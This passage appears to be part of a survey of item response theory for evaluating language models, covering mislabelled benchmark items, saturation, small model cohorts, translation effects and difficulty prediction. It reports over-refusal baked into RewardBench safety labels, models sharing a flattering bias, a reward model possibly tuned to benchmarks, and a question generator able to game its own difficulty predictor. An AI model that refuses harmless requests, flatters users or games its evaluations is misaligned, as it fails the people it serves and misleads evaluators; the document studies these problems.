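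One of the faulty items came from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench. The prompt is a request, in heavy slang, for a scheming South Asian "bird" who runs a technology company. Models that took the word literally wrote about birds and did better than models that understood it to mean a woman. The item's label is right, but a model is more likely to pass if it misunderstands the request.

A faulty grader can also make stronger models score worse on an item than weaker ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Truong and colleagues reviewed 100 GSM8K items and found about 30 invalid, 93% of which had grading problems. They also note that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after an earlier revision of the benchmark.

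The correlation test can flag sound items, as its inventors show mathematically. If a benchmark measures two traits, a sound item whose scores rise with one trait and fall with the other can correlate negatively with the remaining items. A low correlation is therefore a reason to read the item, which may belong on another scale.

### Forcing the ceiling to one or to zero

The most detailed audit of reward-model benchmarks is *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026). Land and Bikel, who work at the AI company Writer, collected 114 models' answers to 20,986 items. The models were released between 2023 and 2026 and include six reward models. To avoid near-duplicate models, they chose ones whose pass/fail patterns all correlated below 0.8 with one another.

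Four of the seven benchmarks test preferences: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The others are GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and of MATH, a set of competition problems.

They used the 4PL because its ceiling, d, is the chance that an extremely able model passes an item. If the label is wrong, the ablest models should reject it, and the ceiling should be low. But a full fit has about 80,000 parameters and can settle on a poor solution. Wrong labels would also distort the abilities that the method needs in order to find them. Land and Bikel therefore split the work into two stages:

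1. They estimated the models' abilities from the 16,300 items whose results correlated above 0.2 with accuracy on the rest of the same benchmark section. In this stage the floor was fixed at the chance of a correct guess and the ceiling at 1, and all items in a section shared one discrimination.
2. They held these abilities fixed and fitted the four parameters of each item separately, for 19,164 items.

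Items were hard to rank by their fitted ceilings, because about 12,400 had a ceiling above 0.999 and 151 had one below 0.001, with little to distinguish the items within either group. Some fits were also wrong. For example, one mislabelled item had a fitted ceiling of 0.73, even though the share of answers marked correct clearly fell as ability rose.

To get a finer ranking, the researchers fitted each item twice more, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0. A ceiling of 1 gives a curve that rises from the floor towards a certain pass. A ceiling of 0 gives a curve that starts at c for weak models and falls towards a certain fail. The score compares the two fits:

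Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

Here ℓ is the log-probability of the observed answers under the fitted curve, averaged over models. A positive score means the falling curve fits better.

For the reversed item in the table, the best falling curve has an ℓ of about −0.43. No rising curve fits the pattern better than a flat line at 50%, which has an ℓ of −0.69. The score is therefore about 0.26, so the ten answers are more than 13 times as probable under the falling curve as under the flat line. The sound item's score is −0.26. The item that measures another trait would also get a positive score, so a flag doesn't prove that a label is wrong.

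### How well the ranking finds wrong labels

To evaluate the scores, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 classify items as correctly labelled, mislabelled or subjective. They then compared several ways of using the same answers to rank the items.

| Ranking by | Average precision | Mislabelled in top 100 | Mislabelled in top 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced-ceiling score | 0.843 | 98% | 95% |
| Failures among the ten ablest models | 0.761 | 89% | 91.5% |
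| Classifier trained on the 4PL parameters | 0.717 | 93% | 90% |
| Low fitted ceiling | 0.703 | 95% | 87% |
| Low correlation with the rest of the section | 0.694 | 98% | 88% |
| Low discrimination in a plain 2PL | 0.642 | 95% | 72.5% |
| Failures among all models | 0.533 | 80% | 73.5% |

Average precision summarizes the whole ranking. For each mislabelled item, we calculate the fraction of items ranked at or above it that are mislabelled, then average these fractions. The result is 1 only when every mislabelled item ranks above every correctly labelled one.

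The forced-ceiling IRT score did best, but counting failures among the ten most able models came close. In the top 200 items, the IRT score found 190 wrong labels and the failure count found 183. The IRT score's advantage was clearest in the top 100, where 98% of its items were mislabelled, compared with 89% for the failure count. A benchmark maintainer who doesn't want to fit a 4PL model can find most of the worst errors by reading the items that the best models fail.

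The percentages in the table exclude items that GPT-5.4 classified as subjective, although a human reviewer would have to read those too. Of the 874 items with a positive score, GPT-5.4 classified 81% as mislabelled or subjective. It classified only 3% of the remaining items that way, but that is roughly 550 of more than 18,000 items. By this count, the method misses about four in ten faulty items. It works well for choosing which items to read first, but a benchmark with no flagged items could still contain errors.

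### Where the wrong labels come from

Land and Bikel read every item that scored above 0.05, except those from GPQA. Their section counts add up to 522 items. They describe three recurring sources of error.

The most common problem was a mechanical rule for deciding which response is better. RM-Bench, for example, has a short, a detailed and a formatted version of each response. Its hard pairs compare a short correct response with a detailed one that contains an error, to test whether a reward model scores style above substance. Some short versions had almost no content left. One prompt asked for an implementation of a sorting algorithm in a particular programming language, and the response marked as better described the algorithm in one sentence and gave no code. Of the hard chat pairs that entered the fit, 32% had a positive score, compared with under 1% of the GSM8K and MATH questions.

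Other errors came from older benchmarks. One GSM8K problem is about how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The answer is 240, but the key gives 150, and the multiple-choice version doesn't include 240 as an option. Another question, about a hawk dropping its prey, had the correct answer, 209.1 metres, in its original source. Researchers who converted it to a ten-option format for MMLU-Pro, an academic knowledge test, marked 198.7 as correct, and JudgeBench copied the mistake.

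The third source was items with no single best answer, such as two sensible slogans for an environmental charity. One MATH item had two options that differed only by a space. Land and Bikel point out that close pairs may still be usable for training, where noise averages out over many examples, but benchmark scoring assumes that every label is correct.

In every mislabelled item found in the safety part of RewardBench, the response labelled as better refused a plainly harmless request. In one item, a user wanted help drafting a legal notice about a shared fence, and the preferred response declined. Language models trained with a reward model that learned from such labels would refuse too much.

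### Items on which every model agrees

Before fitting, Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items because every generative model gave the same answer. Going by their counts, about 920 of these were safety items, although safety items made up only about a fifth of the collection. This is another case of saturation, since the models agree on clear safety cases and these pairs can't be used to rank them.

All the generative models disagreed with the label on 27 of the removed items. The researchers inspected each one and judged 22 to be mislabelled and 5 to be subjective. In one of them, a user asks why white clouds should not be allowed near schools. The response labelled as better is a general statement about school safety, while the other response points out that the question makes no sense. An evaluator who discards such items without reading them may therefore throw away the clearest errors in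 the benchmark.

The other removed items, on which all models agreed with the label, are harder to judge, because the table of answers can't be used to detect a wrong label if every model makes the same mistake.

### A reward model that agreed with the errors

Wrong labels can also help identify a model that has learned the benchmark. On preference items with high scores, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B chose the response marked as better 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the other reward models. It also scored highly on RewardBench 2. It did not show this tendency on the factual questions.

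Land and Bikel suggest two explanations. The model's developers trained it on 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, which may overlap with the benchmarks. The developers may also have tuned the model or its data to raise benchmark scores without including any test items. The model's answers are consistent with both explanations, and the developers have not released the training data for this version. A model could also match a benchmark's labelling rule innocently, for example because it learned to prefer short responses. The result doesn't prove contamination, but it is a good reason to check for overlap before trusting the leaderboard score.

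### When strong models share a mistake

The 95% precision figure depends on GPT-5.4 being right. The method flags items where strong models disagree with the label, and GPT-5.4 then reads strong models' arguments for each side and judges which side is right. If strong models share a bias, it could cause them to flag a correct label and GPT-5.4 to confirm the error.

Suppose human annotators prefer a response that tells a user their business plan is poor, and the strongest models all prefer one that flatters the user. The item would get a high score, and a judge with the same preference as the models would mark the human label as wrong. This is more worrying for judgements about flattery, political balance or when caution becomes unhelpful, where developers most need human labels, than for arithmetic, where anyone can check the answer.

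If strong models share a preference for long responses, for example, they will fail RM-Bench's hard pairs because of the very bias the benchmark was meant to detect, and the method will flag the labels as wrong. When the short response is one sentence with no code, the researchers are clearly right that the label is wrong. The label is harder to judge when the short response omits only a little.

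In one of several checks, Land and Bikel removed GPT-5.4 from the 114 models and repeated the fit. The ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.999, and precision in the top 100 stayed at 98%, which shows that the scores don't depend on GPT-5.4's own answers. Land and Bikel acknowledge that this check doesn't address a bias that GPT-5.4 shares with the other 113 models.

Their reading of the 522 items is better evidence, because people made the final judgements on the published examples. They found GPT-5.4 detected many real errors but sometimes defended a label they would have called subjective. But this review covers only items the method had flagged. A stronger test would have people label a random mixture of flagged and unflagged items without seeing the scores or the models' arguments. The expert reviews by Truong and colleagues are closer to an independent check, since one of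 AIR-Bench's original authors judged its items, but those reviews tested a different method.

Land and Bikel also tested the method on GPQA Diamond. They assumed that all its labels were correct, because its questions are too specialized for GPT-5.4 to adjudicate reliably. Six of its 165 questions (3.6%) had positive scores, against 4.6% for the whole collection. On these six, weak models guessed almost at random, while strong models settled on the same tempting wrong answer. This produces the same falling curve as a wrong label. Some of the six keys may be wrong, but if they are right, the method flags difficult expert questions nearly as often as ordinary ones. Land and Bikel therefore treat a high score as a reason to review a label rather than as a correction.

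Precision in the top 100 also rose with the number of models, from 71% with seven to 85% with 15, 90% with 29 and 97% with 57. With seven models, simply counting failures did slightly better, at 75%. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations for their own method. Using models from different organizations helps against mistakes that come from one company's training data, but not against those that the whole industry shares.

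### Surveys of item quality

Other surveys have also found many uninformative items, but their figures depend heavily on the models they used. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) fitted a 2PL model to each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, using records from about 6,500 language models. Of the 14,042 questions, 3,697 had an estimated discrimination of exactly zero. The share was 44% for moral scenarios, the subject closest to alignment, and under 3% for high school government and politics.

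These zeros probably come from several of the faults in the table of ten models, because the fit didn't allow negative values. A question with a reversed key would get a zero, as would an ambiguous one. Most of the models came from an archived leaderboard of open models, and many of them may have been guessing on the harder subjects, so some of the same questions could separate stronger models well.

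Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, studied a larger set of 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. They estimated the four parameters of the 4PL with a neural network and found that few items had a difficulty above 1, while the best models had abilities above 3. Science benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA had many items with low ceilings, which the researchers attribute mainly to vague or flawed questions.

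That survey used only 12 models. Twelve pass-or-fail answers can form only 4,096 patterns, so on average at least ten items share each pattern, and the network wasn't given the text that might distinguish them. The estimates were fairly stable when the researchers refitted them on random subsets of items, but they didn't test whether the estimates would hold with other models. A low ceiling could also mean that a question was too hard for the models of the time. Land and Bikel treated GPQA's keys as correct, while Zhou and colleagues took its low ceilings as signs of poor design. A subject expert would have to check a given question to settle the disagreement.

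Their most useful result is that choosing items by Fisher information, which takes both discrimination and difficulty into account, gave a ranking of the strong models that correlated at 0.90 with human preferences, compared with 0.24 for the full set. When they instead kept the 1,000 items with the highest discrimination, the strong models all got the same score, because those items separated weak models from strong ones and every strong model passed them.

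Different faults can also push difficulty in opposite directions. *BenchMarker* (2026) checked multiple-choice questions for signs of contamination, shortcuts and bad writing, and compared their IRT difficulties. In MMLU, contaminated questions were easier than clean ones (−0.42 against −0.06), while questions with two or more writing flaws were harder than better-written ones (−0.14 against −0.37). Questions with any flaw had almost the same difficulty as questions with none. A benchmark's average difficulty can therefore look normal even when most of its questions are flawed.

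### Publishing results for each item

Outsiders need results for individual items to look for mislabelled or uninformative ones, but developers often publish only the total score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should also release each prompt, response and score, and the test settings. The paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

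One of their examples is a task from bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tests. The model reads that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and must say what Emily fears. The researchers grouped 1,000 such items by how models' results on them varied together. The groups matched the animal in the answer almost perfectly. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The task is supposed to measure deduction, but passing seems to depend partly on which animal a model tends to name, and the total score doesn't show this.

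The main objection to publishing items is that they can leak into training data. The position paper argues that developers who know the test items can filter them out more easily, and that outsiders can use the responses to investigate suspected leaks. Filtering works only if developers want to do it. The paper also accepts holding some items back, limiting access to verified researchers and delaying release. These safeguards seem especially important for safety tests, since published prompts and responses could show developers and attackers which requests a model refuses.

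A second objection is that releasing the responses takes extra work. Models have already produced them by the time anyone computes a score, so this needs no new runs. But someone still has to convert, check and store the data, and the paper concedes that a shared archive needs sustained effort from many groups. Land and Bikel's method would benefit directly, because a maintainer could rerun the audit whenever someone adds a stronger model's results.

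### When to keep an item that doesn't discriminate

Discrimination describes how well an item ranks a particular set of models, but it doesn't measure how much harm a failure would cause. Suppose a prompt asks for help making a dangerous virus spread more easily, and all 100 models tested refuse. The item's discrimination can't be estimated, and an adaptive test would have no basis for selecting it. But if the next model complies, its developer needs to know, even if the model does well on everything else.

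Prompts that nearly every model passes can still be worth testing, just as driving examiners check that candidates stop at red lights although nearly all of them do. An evaluator can keep these prompts on a separate list that every model must pass, try each one many times and report every failure. Averaging them into the main score would hide these failures, since one failure among 1,000 items changes the score by only a tenth of a percentage point.

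Other uninformative items need different treatment. A sound question that every model fails may become useful for testing stronger models. The evaluator can move an item that measures another trait to a separate scale, and a preference pair with a reversed label only needs its label corrected. Ambiguous items are the hardest to justify keeping, unless the evaluator can rewrite them or accept more than one answer.

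Deleting pairs with contested labels requires more caution than deleting pairs with arithmetic errors. If maintainers deleted every pair on which strong models disagreed with the human annotators, those models would agree closely with the annotators on the remaining pairs, even if they had not learned what people value.

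## Whether estimates hold with few models and several traits

Decisions to keep, repair or delete an item depend on its estimated difficulty and discrimination, and testing a different set of models could change those estimates considerably. The usual fitting methods come from human exams, which have far more test takers and fewer questions than most AI benchmarks.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested whether the fitting methods still work on AI evaluation data, which has few models, many items, and abilities that may be skewed or clustered instead of following a bell curve. Clusters leave gaps in the ability scale. If half the models have abilities near −1.5, the other half have abilities near 1.5, and only the upper group passes an item, the item's difficulty could be almost anywhere in between.

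### Simulations with known parameters

Nobody knows the true difficulty of a real item, so researchers check fitting methods on simulated answers. In the procedure described in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026), researchers treat a fitted IRT model as the truth, use it to calculate the probability of each pass, and randomly draw a new table of passes and fails from those probabilities. They then refit the model to the new table and compare the new estimates with the values that generated it.

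Jiang and colleagues took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated answers under three common IRT models. Across 18,000 conditions, they compared four fitting methods:

- Marginal maximum likelihood averages over the abilities that each model might have.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of parameter values, whose spread shows the uncertainty. It is usually slow.
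- Variational inference looks for a simple distribution that approximates those plausible values, which is faster.
- The neural pseudo-Siamese estimator is the neural network that Zhou and colleagues used.

Jiang and colleagues found that the classical methods can become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable methods still run, but their rankings and item parameters can be unreliable when there are few models or the models' abilities don't follow a bell curve. This is a serious problem for safety evaluators, who often have a large benchmark and few models. The estimates may be even less reliable on real data, because the simulated answers were drawn from an IRT model and so satisfy its assumptions.

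The neural method also originally gave estimates without a measure of uncertainty. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) added uncertainty for abilities and difficulties without retraining the network. The method had to hold discrimination fixed to get well-calibrated uncertainty, so it leaves out uncertainty about discrimination.

The table shows roughly how the standard error of an item's estimated difficulty depends on the number of models. The figures are for an item with a true discrimination of 1 and models whose abilities are known and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

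| Models | Item that half the models pass | Item that 97% pass, 1PL | Item that 97% pass, 2PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

The easy item has a true difficulty of −4, and a 2PL fitted to responses from 200 models would give a 95% interval of about −7 to −1. A prior would narrow this interval, but mainly by pulling the estimate towards typical values. The 1PL does much better because it doesn't have to estimate discrimination from the few models that fail the item.

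The precision of an item's parameters depends mainly on how many models answered it, so adding items wouldn't help much. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu with at least 100 models, the errors in item parameters fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models.

### Related models and repeated evidence

Fitting programs treat each model's answers as independent evidence, but many models share training data or descend from the same base model. Suppose a flaw in Alibaba's training data made all 36 Qwen models in the 192-model safety study comply with a prompt that every other model refuses. The prompt would have a population difficulty of 19%, and the fit would count 36 independent failures even though all of them had the same cause.

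A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. If N models come in families of m, they provide about as much evidence as N / (1 + (m − 1)r) unrelated models, where r is the correlation between family members in the part of their answers that ability and difficulty don't explain. For 200 models in families of four, the formula gives 200 if r is 0, 80 if r is 0.5, and 50 if the family members are identical (r = 1). With r at 0.5, the true standard errors would be about 1.6 times as large as those the fitting program reports.

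Some entries in a model catalogue may be the same model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 16 entries a second time. Two entries' answers differed from each other on 8.0–9.4% of items, while each entry's new answers differed from its own earlier ones on 10.0–10.2%, so the two names probably refer to the same weights.

Takayama and Shimizu warn that their roughly 6,500 leaderboard records are not 6,500 independently developed models. In one subject, models derived from Mistral formed a separate band when the researchers plotted ability against the average probability of a correct answer. They also point out that asking the same model again can reduce noise but doesn't add an independent respondent.

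Related models can also inflate results on held-out models. A random split often puts one version of a model in the calibration cohort and a closely related one among the test models. Holding out whole families would show more clearly whether the item parameters work for a new developer's model. Land and Bikel's rule against near-duplicate models also reduces the problem.

### Models with the same score and different failures

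The standard IRT models also assume that one ability explains how a model does on every item. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for patterns that a single ability doesn't explain, using results from 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

Their latent-space model places every language model and every item on a two-dimensional map. The log-odds of a pass are

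θ + β − distance

where β is how easy the item is and the distance is between the model and the item on the map. If θ + β is 1, a model at the same point as the item has a 73% chance of passing, while a model two units away has a 27% chance. Two models with the same θ can therefore have different chances on the same item.

Web of Lies, a BBH task, has yes-or-no questions. BgGPT passed all 122 items whose correct answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose correct answer was "No". Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Their scores were 49% and 51%, so a Rasch fit to this task would give them almost the same ability estimate and predict similar results for both on every item.

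BgGPT probably answered "Yes" every time, although the data record only whether each answer was correct. If it did, local independence also fails, because the 122 passes reflect one repeated response and not 122 separate successes.

In another comparison, a Phi-3 variant and a DeepSeek model differed by 14 correct answers in total, but they disagreed on 2,158 items, with one correct and the other wrong. Two models that answered independently, each with a 56% chance of being correct on every item, would disagree on about 2,800 items, so equally able models can disagree often without any special interaction between models and items.

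Predictions of hidden answers are better evidence. Luo and colleagues hid about a tenth of 100 models' answers and compared two ways of predicting them. The first allowed each model to do better or worse on each combination of task and correct answer. The second also used the map, which reduced the average log loss from 0.3538 to 0.3320 and improved predictions in all ten repetitions. The typical probability given to the actual result rose from about 70% to 72%. The researchers measured this small gain on the same models and items they used in the fit.

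The choice of what to count as ability had a much larger effect on rankings. Removing the estimated effect of which answer was correct lowered the Phi-3 variant from 396th to 814th and raised the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th. The median model moved 61 places. But the adjusted ranking isn't necessarily fairer. In a separate test with 17 models, a similar adjustment for option labels reduced the ranking's correlation with one based on the full text of the options from 0.98 to 0.88.

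Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, compared giving each language model a single ability with giving it a separate ability for each dataset. They used results from 172 language models on 22 datasets covering both capabilities and safety, and predicted a random fifth of the answers. A Rasch model reached an AUROC of 0.83 with single abilities and 0.87 with separate ones.

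They conclude from the 0.83 that one ability explains performance well, but most of the predictive power came from differences in question difficulty. A formula can predict many answers correctly from difficulty alone, because nearly all models pass the easiest questions and fail the hardest. The gain from using separate abilities is therefore more informative, and it fits the finding that safety benchmarks measure at least two traits.

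For groups of items that share a template or source text, a testlet term may be enough. It gives each model a small adjustment for each group, so that a tendency affecting its answers across the group has less effect on its overall ability estimate. The study of short-answer grading added such terms to a 1PL.

### The same items in other languages

Translating an item can also change its parameters. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters on two translated benchmarks, MGSM (250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages) and Global MMLU (400 academic questions in seven languages). They fitted the 1PL, 2PL and 3PL separately in each language. The table shows the average correlation between an item's parameters in two languages.

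| Parameter | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (1PL) | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Floor for guessing (3PL) | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Knowing that a mathematics problem separates models well in one language barely helps predict whether its translation will. When the researchers split the models into two halves within each language, the parameters from the two halves agreed strongly, which suggests that the difference between languages is real rather than noise.

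Even difficulty varied widely between languages. On MGSM, item difficulties had a correlation of 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. After adjusting for the overall difficulty of each language, Dhar and colleagues found that 48% of the mathematics items they tested were significantly easier or harder than in English. The average shift was 1.14 units, enough to change a 50% chance of passing to 24% or 76%. On Global MMLU, 32% of items shifted significantly.

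Small models may know little Swahili or Telugu, so a mathematics problem in those languages partly tests whether the model can read it. The study included no refusal benchmarks, but an evaluator who translates one should recheck its items before reusing the English parameters. The shifts affect particular items, so retranslating or removing those items may be enough.

### Choosing between the 1PL and the 2PL

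Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected the 1PL on all eight safety benchmarks, while Truong and colleagues found that the 2PL and 3PL predicted answers no better than the Rasch model. The different conclusions probably have more to do with how each group compared the IRT models than with how many language models they had. Truong and colleagues suggest that they had too few, but their 172 is close to the 192 in the safety study.

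The safety study asked whether separate discriminations improved the fit by more than chance would explain. On AdvBench, the 2PL has about 520 more parameters than the 1PL, and it improved the fit by about 2,045 points, measured as twice the gain in log-likelihood. Two common criteria charge for the extra parameters at different rates:

| Criterion | Charge per parameter | Total charge | Result for the 2PL |
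|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2 | About 1,040 | Better by 1,005 |
| BIC | About 5.1 | About 2,680 | Worse by 632 |

The 2PL had the better AIC on all eight benchmarks, while the 1PL had the better BIC on all except Health-ORSC. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute the BIC result to its heavier penalty for extra parameters and point to the wide spread in their estimated discriminations. Part of that spread must be noise, because discrimination estimates from about 170 models are imprecise.

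Related models can also change the result of such a comparison. If the cohort were 85 pairs of identical models, the 85 distinct models would provide only half of the improvement, or about 1,022 points. This is less than AIC's penalty, so the 1PL would have the better AIC. The real cohort has much less duplication, and a standard significance test would reject equal discriminations even in this extreme case.

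Truong and colleagues instead asked whether the estimated discriminations helped predict hidden answers. Both groups may be right, because items can differ in discrimination even when the estimates are too noisy to improve predictions. Their table was also missing many answers, and some questions had answers from as few as 30 language models. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so improvements in the predicted probabilities may not change it.

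Discrimination can even make a short test worse. Dhar and colleagues fitted each IRT model to 80% of their language models and kept the half of the items with the highest Fisher information at average ability. They then compared how the remaining language models ranked on those items with how they ranked on all items.

| Items chosen with | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1PL | 0.97 | 1.00 |
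| 2PL | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 3PL | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Random choice | About 0.96 | About 0.7 |

The correlation of 1.00 on Global MMLU suggests that the other half of the items hardly affected the ranking, so this was probably an easy case for the 1PL. The target was also plain accuracy, which weights every item equally. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more parameters give a better selection. When the researchers selected items in one language and tested them in another, selecting by average accuracy did about as well as the 1PL (0.88 on Global MMLU for both).

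With about a hundred models or fewer, the 1PL or plain pass rates seem the safer default. The 2PL is more useful for adaptive testing and for finding faulty items, where differences in discrimination matter most. For these uses, it needs priors and a test on held-out models. The 4PL needs even more data. In the safety study, it fit several benchmarks worse than the 3PL did. Since the 4PL includes the 3PL as a special case, its best fit can't be worse, so the fitting program had failed to find it.

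### Fitting IRT to answer probabilities

Evaluators can get more information from each model instead of adding models. Suppose two models choose the right option on a multiple-choice question, one giving it a probability of 95% and the other 40%. A pass-or-fail table records the same result for both. Takayama and Shimizu developed a fractional-response version of the 2PL that can use the probabilities directly, along with passes and fails from models whose probabilities aren't available.

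For each answer, the method minimizes

−[q log μ + (1 − q) log(1 − μ)]

where μ is the chance of a pass that the 2PL predicts. For a pass or fail, q is 1 or 0, and this is the usual 2PL fit. For a probability response, q is the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The formula works for both because it pushes the prediction up or down in proportion to q − μ. These pushes cancel out on average if the mean of q equals μ.

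A probability usually varies less around its mean than a pass or fail does, so it gives more information about the item. In simulations with 100 items, Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 models with pass-or-fail results. Adding 50 models with probabilities improved the item parameter estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with pass-or-fail results. But adding some pass-or-fail models to 100 models with probabilities initially made the estimates worse, because the method gave the noisier answers equal weight.

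The size of these gains depends on how little the simulated probabilities varied, which the researchers chose and did not measure on real models. The simulations also assumed that pass/fail responses and probability responses have the same mean, which may not be true in real data. For example, if a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 and always chooses its most probable answer, its probability response is 0.6 but its pass rate is 1.

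Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU probabilities from one leaderboard with passes and fails from another. For 22 models on both leaderboards, the pass-or-fail results tended to give higher ability estimates. Most of the overall difference in scores disappeared when the researchers replaced the probabilities with each model's most probable choice.

The method connects one model's uncertainty with the answers of many models, but it needs an answer key to count a confident wrong answer as a failure. Open-ended safety prompts have no answer options, but the method also accepts counts from repeated attempts, such as seven refusals out of ten. Each attempt counts equally, so an evaluator should test every model the same number of times or adjust the weights. Otherwise, a model with ten attempts would count ten times as much as a model with one.

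Using probabilities doesn't make difficulty meaningful for an item with almost no discrimination. The fitting program estimates the slope s and intercept t in a logistic function of sθ + t, then calculates the difficulty as −t/s. If t is 0.5, the difficulty is −0.5 for a slope of 1, −5 for a slope of 0.1 and −50 for a slope of 0.01.

The last two curves are nearly the same for the models in a typical cohort. Between abilities of −2 and 2, predicted pass rates range from 57% to 67% on one curve and from 62% to 63% on the other. A small error in the slope can therefore change the estimated difficulty by dozens of units while barely changing the predictions. On MMLU's high school mathematics questions, 121 of 270 items had an estimated slope of exactly zero, which leaves their difficulty undefined.

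Takayama and Shimizu summarized each subject by the median difficulty of items with a positive slope, because one badly estimated item could dominate an average. An evaluator who needs a value for every item could instead report the predicted pass rate of a model with average ability, which is 62% for all three slopes.

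## Predicting the difficulty of new items from their text

Nobody has answered a newly written item yet, so there are no responses to fit a model to. Li and colleagues describe how exam boards collect responses through field testing. The boards place new questions in a live exam without counting them toward students' scores, then estimate the questions' difficulty from the students' answers.

An evaluator could likewise run each new item on many language models, but the cost grows with every item. Running the 5,255 items of the 192-model safety study on every model produces about a million responses, and a judge has to grade each one. Running items this way could also expose a confidential test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent their prompts through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to the companies hosting the models. This does little harm with public benchmarks, but it would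 reveal a secret test's prompts to every company involved.

The alternative is to predict difficulty from the item's text. This is an old aim in education, and *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) notes that attempts on medical exams have had limited success.

### A predictor trained on 22 datasets

Truong and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to 22 datasets and also used them to train a predictor of a question's difficulty from its text. The published version of their study covers 183 language models (the preprint had 172) and 78,712 questions.

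Instead of estimating each question's difficulty separately, Truong and colleagues used one formula for all questions:

b = w · e + k

Here e is the question's embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that Llama 3.1 8B uses to represent the text. The weights w and the constant k are the same for every question, so after training, predicting a new question's difficulty requires only its embedding. The researchers trained one predictor for each dataset and a global predictor for all of them. For the global predictor, according to their preprint, they put a short description of the dataset before each question.

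Their slides describe two ways to find the weights. The first fits the difficulties, then chooses the weights that best reproduce them. The second estimates the weights and the models' abilities together, choosing the values that make the observed passes and fails most probable.

On questions left out of training, the predicted difficulties did about as well as ordinary fitted ones at predicting answers and at producing abilities that matched average scores. Almost any difficulties would do well on the second measure. When all models take the same questions, even random difficulties would rank the models in the same order as their average scores, because a Rasch ranking depends only on how many questions each model passes. The first measure is better evidence, but neither measures how far a predicted difficulty typically is from the fitted one.

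Four of the datasets concern safety or related traits: AIR-Bench, TruthfulQA, BBQ and Civil Comments. They contain 47% of the questions, but most of these come from Civil Comments, where the task is to judge whether an online comment is toxic. Only AIR-Bench tests refusal, with 4,985 questions and 41 models. Truong and colleagues report close agreement across all datasets but give no separate figures for safety, so it is unclear whether text predicts refusals as well as it predicts mathematics results.

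They also used AIR-Bench to compare four versions of GPT-3.5. The estimated abilities were 0.79 for the March 2023 version, 0.99 for June, 0.02 for November and −0.63 for version 0125. OpenAI released version 0125 in January 2024, so by this measure the newest version was the least safe. The paper misdates it to January 2023 and concludes that safety first improved and then declined.

### The saving in queries

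Truong and colleagues report that adaptive testing needed on average 50% fewer questions than random testing, and up to 82% fewer, to reach 95% reliability. Reliability is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared standard error to the variance of the ability estimates.

This saving comes from choosing questions adaptively, so an evaluator could get it with ordinary fitted difficulties too. The researchers also simulated the 200 test takers, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy an adaptive test loses when the predicted difficulties are wrong.

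The absolute numbers are hard to reconcile with the described setup. On AIR-Bench, 31 adaptive questions were reportedly enough. A Rasch item provides at most 0.25 units of information, so 31 items provide at most 7.75, which makes the standard error at least 0.36. If abilities have a standard deviation of 1, as in the simulation, the reliability would be at most about 89%, and reaching 95% would take at least 76 questions.

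In a post about the study, the researchers report some evidence from a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, which they had left out of the calibration. On Civil Comments, adaptive testing estimated the model's ability more accurately than random testing did over the first 200 questions.

### Writing questions at a requested difficulty

An adaptive test works best with a large bank of questions at every level of difficulty. To fill gaps in the bank, Truong and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to write questions of a requested difficulty. They first trained it on existing questions, each paired with its dataset's description and predicted difficulty. They then used reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer a new question's predicted difficulty was to the requested one. To produce a question, the model writes 64 candidates, and the one with the closest predicted difficulty is kept.

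The average gap between requested and predicted difficulty was 0.12 units in training and 0.15 in testing, about a tenth of the gap without the second stage and candidate selection. But the same predictor supplied the reward, selected among the candidates and measured the gap. If it wrongly rates items with slang as harder, the generator can reach its target by adding slang, and the measured gap will be small even if the items are no harder.

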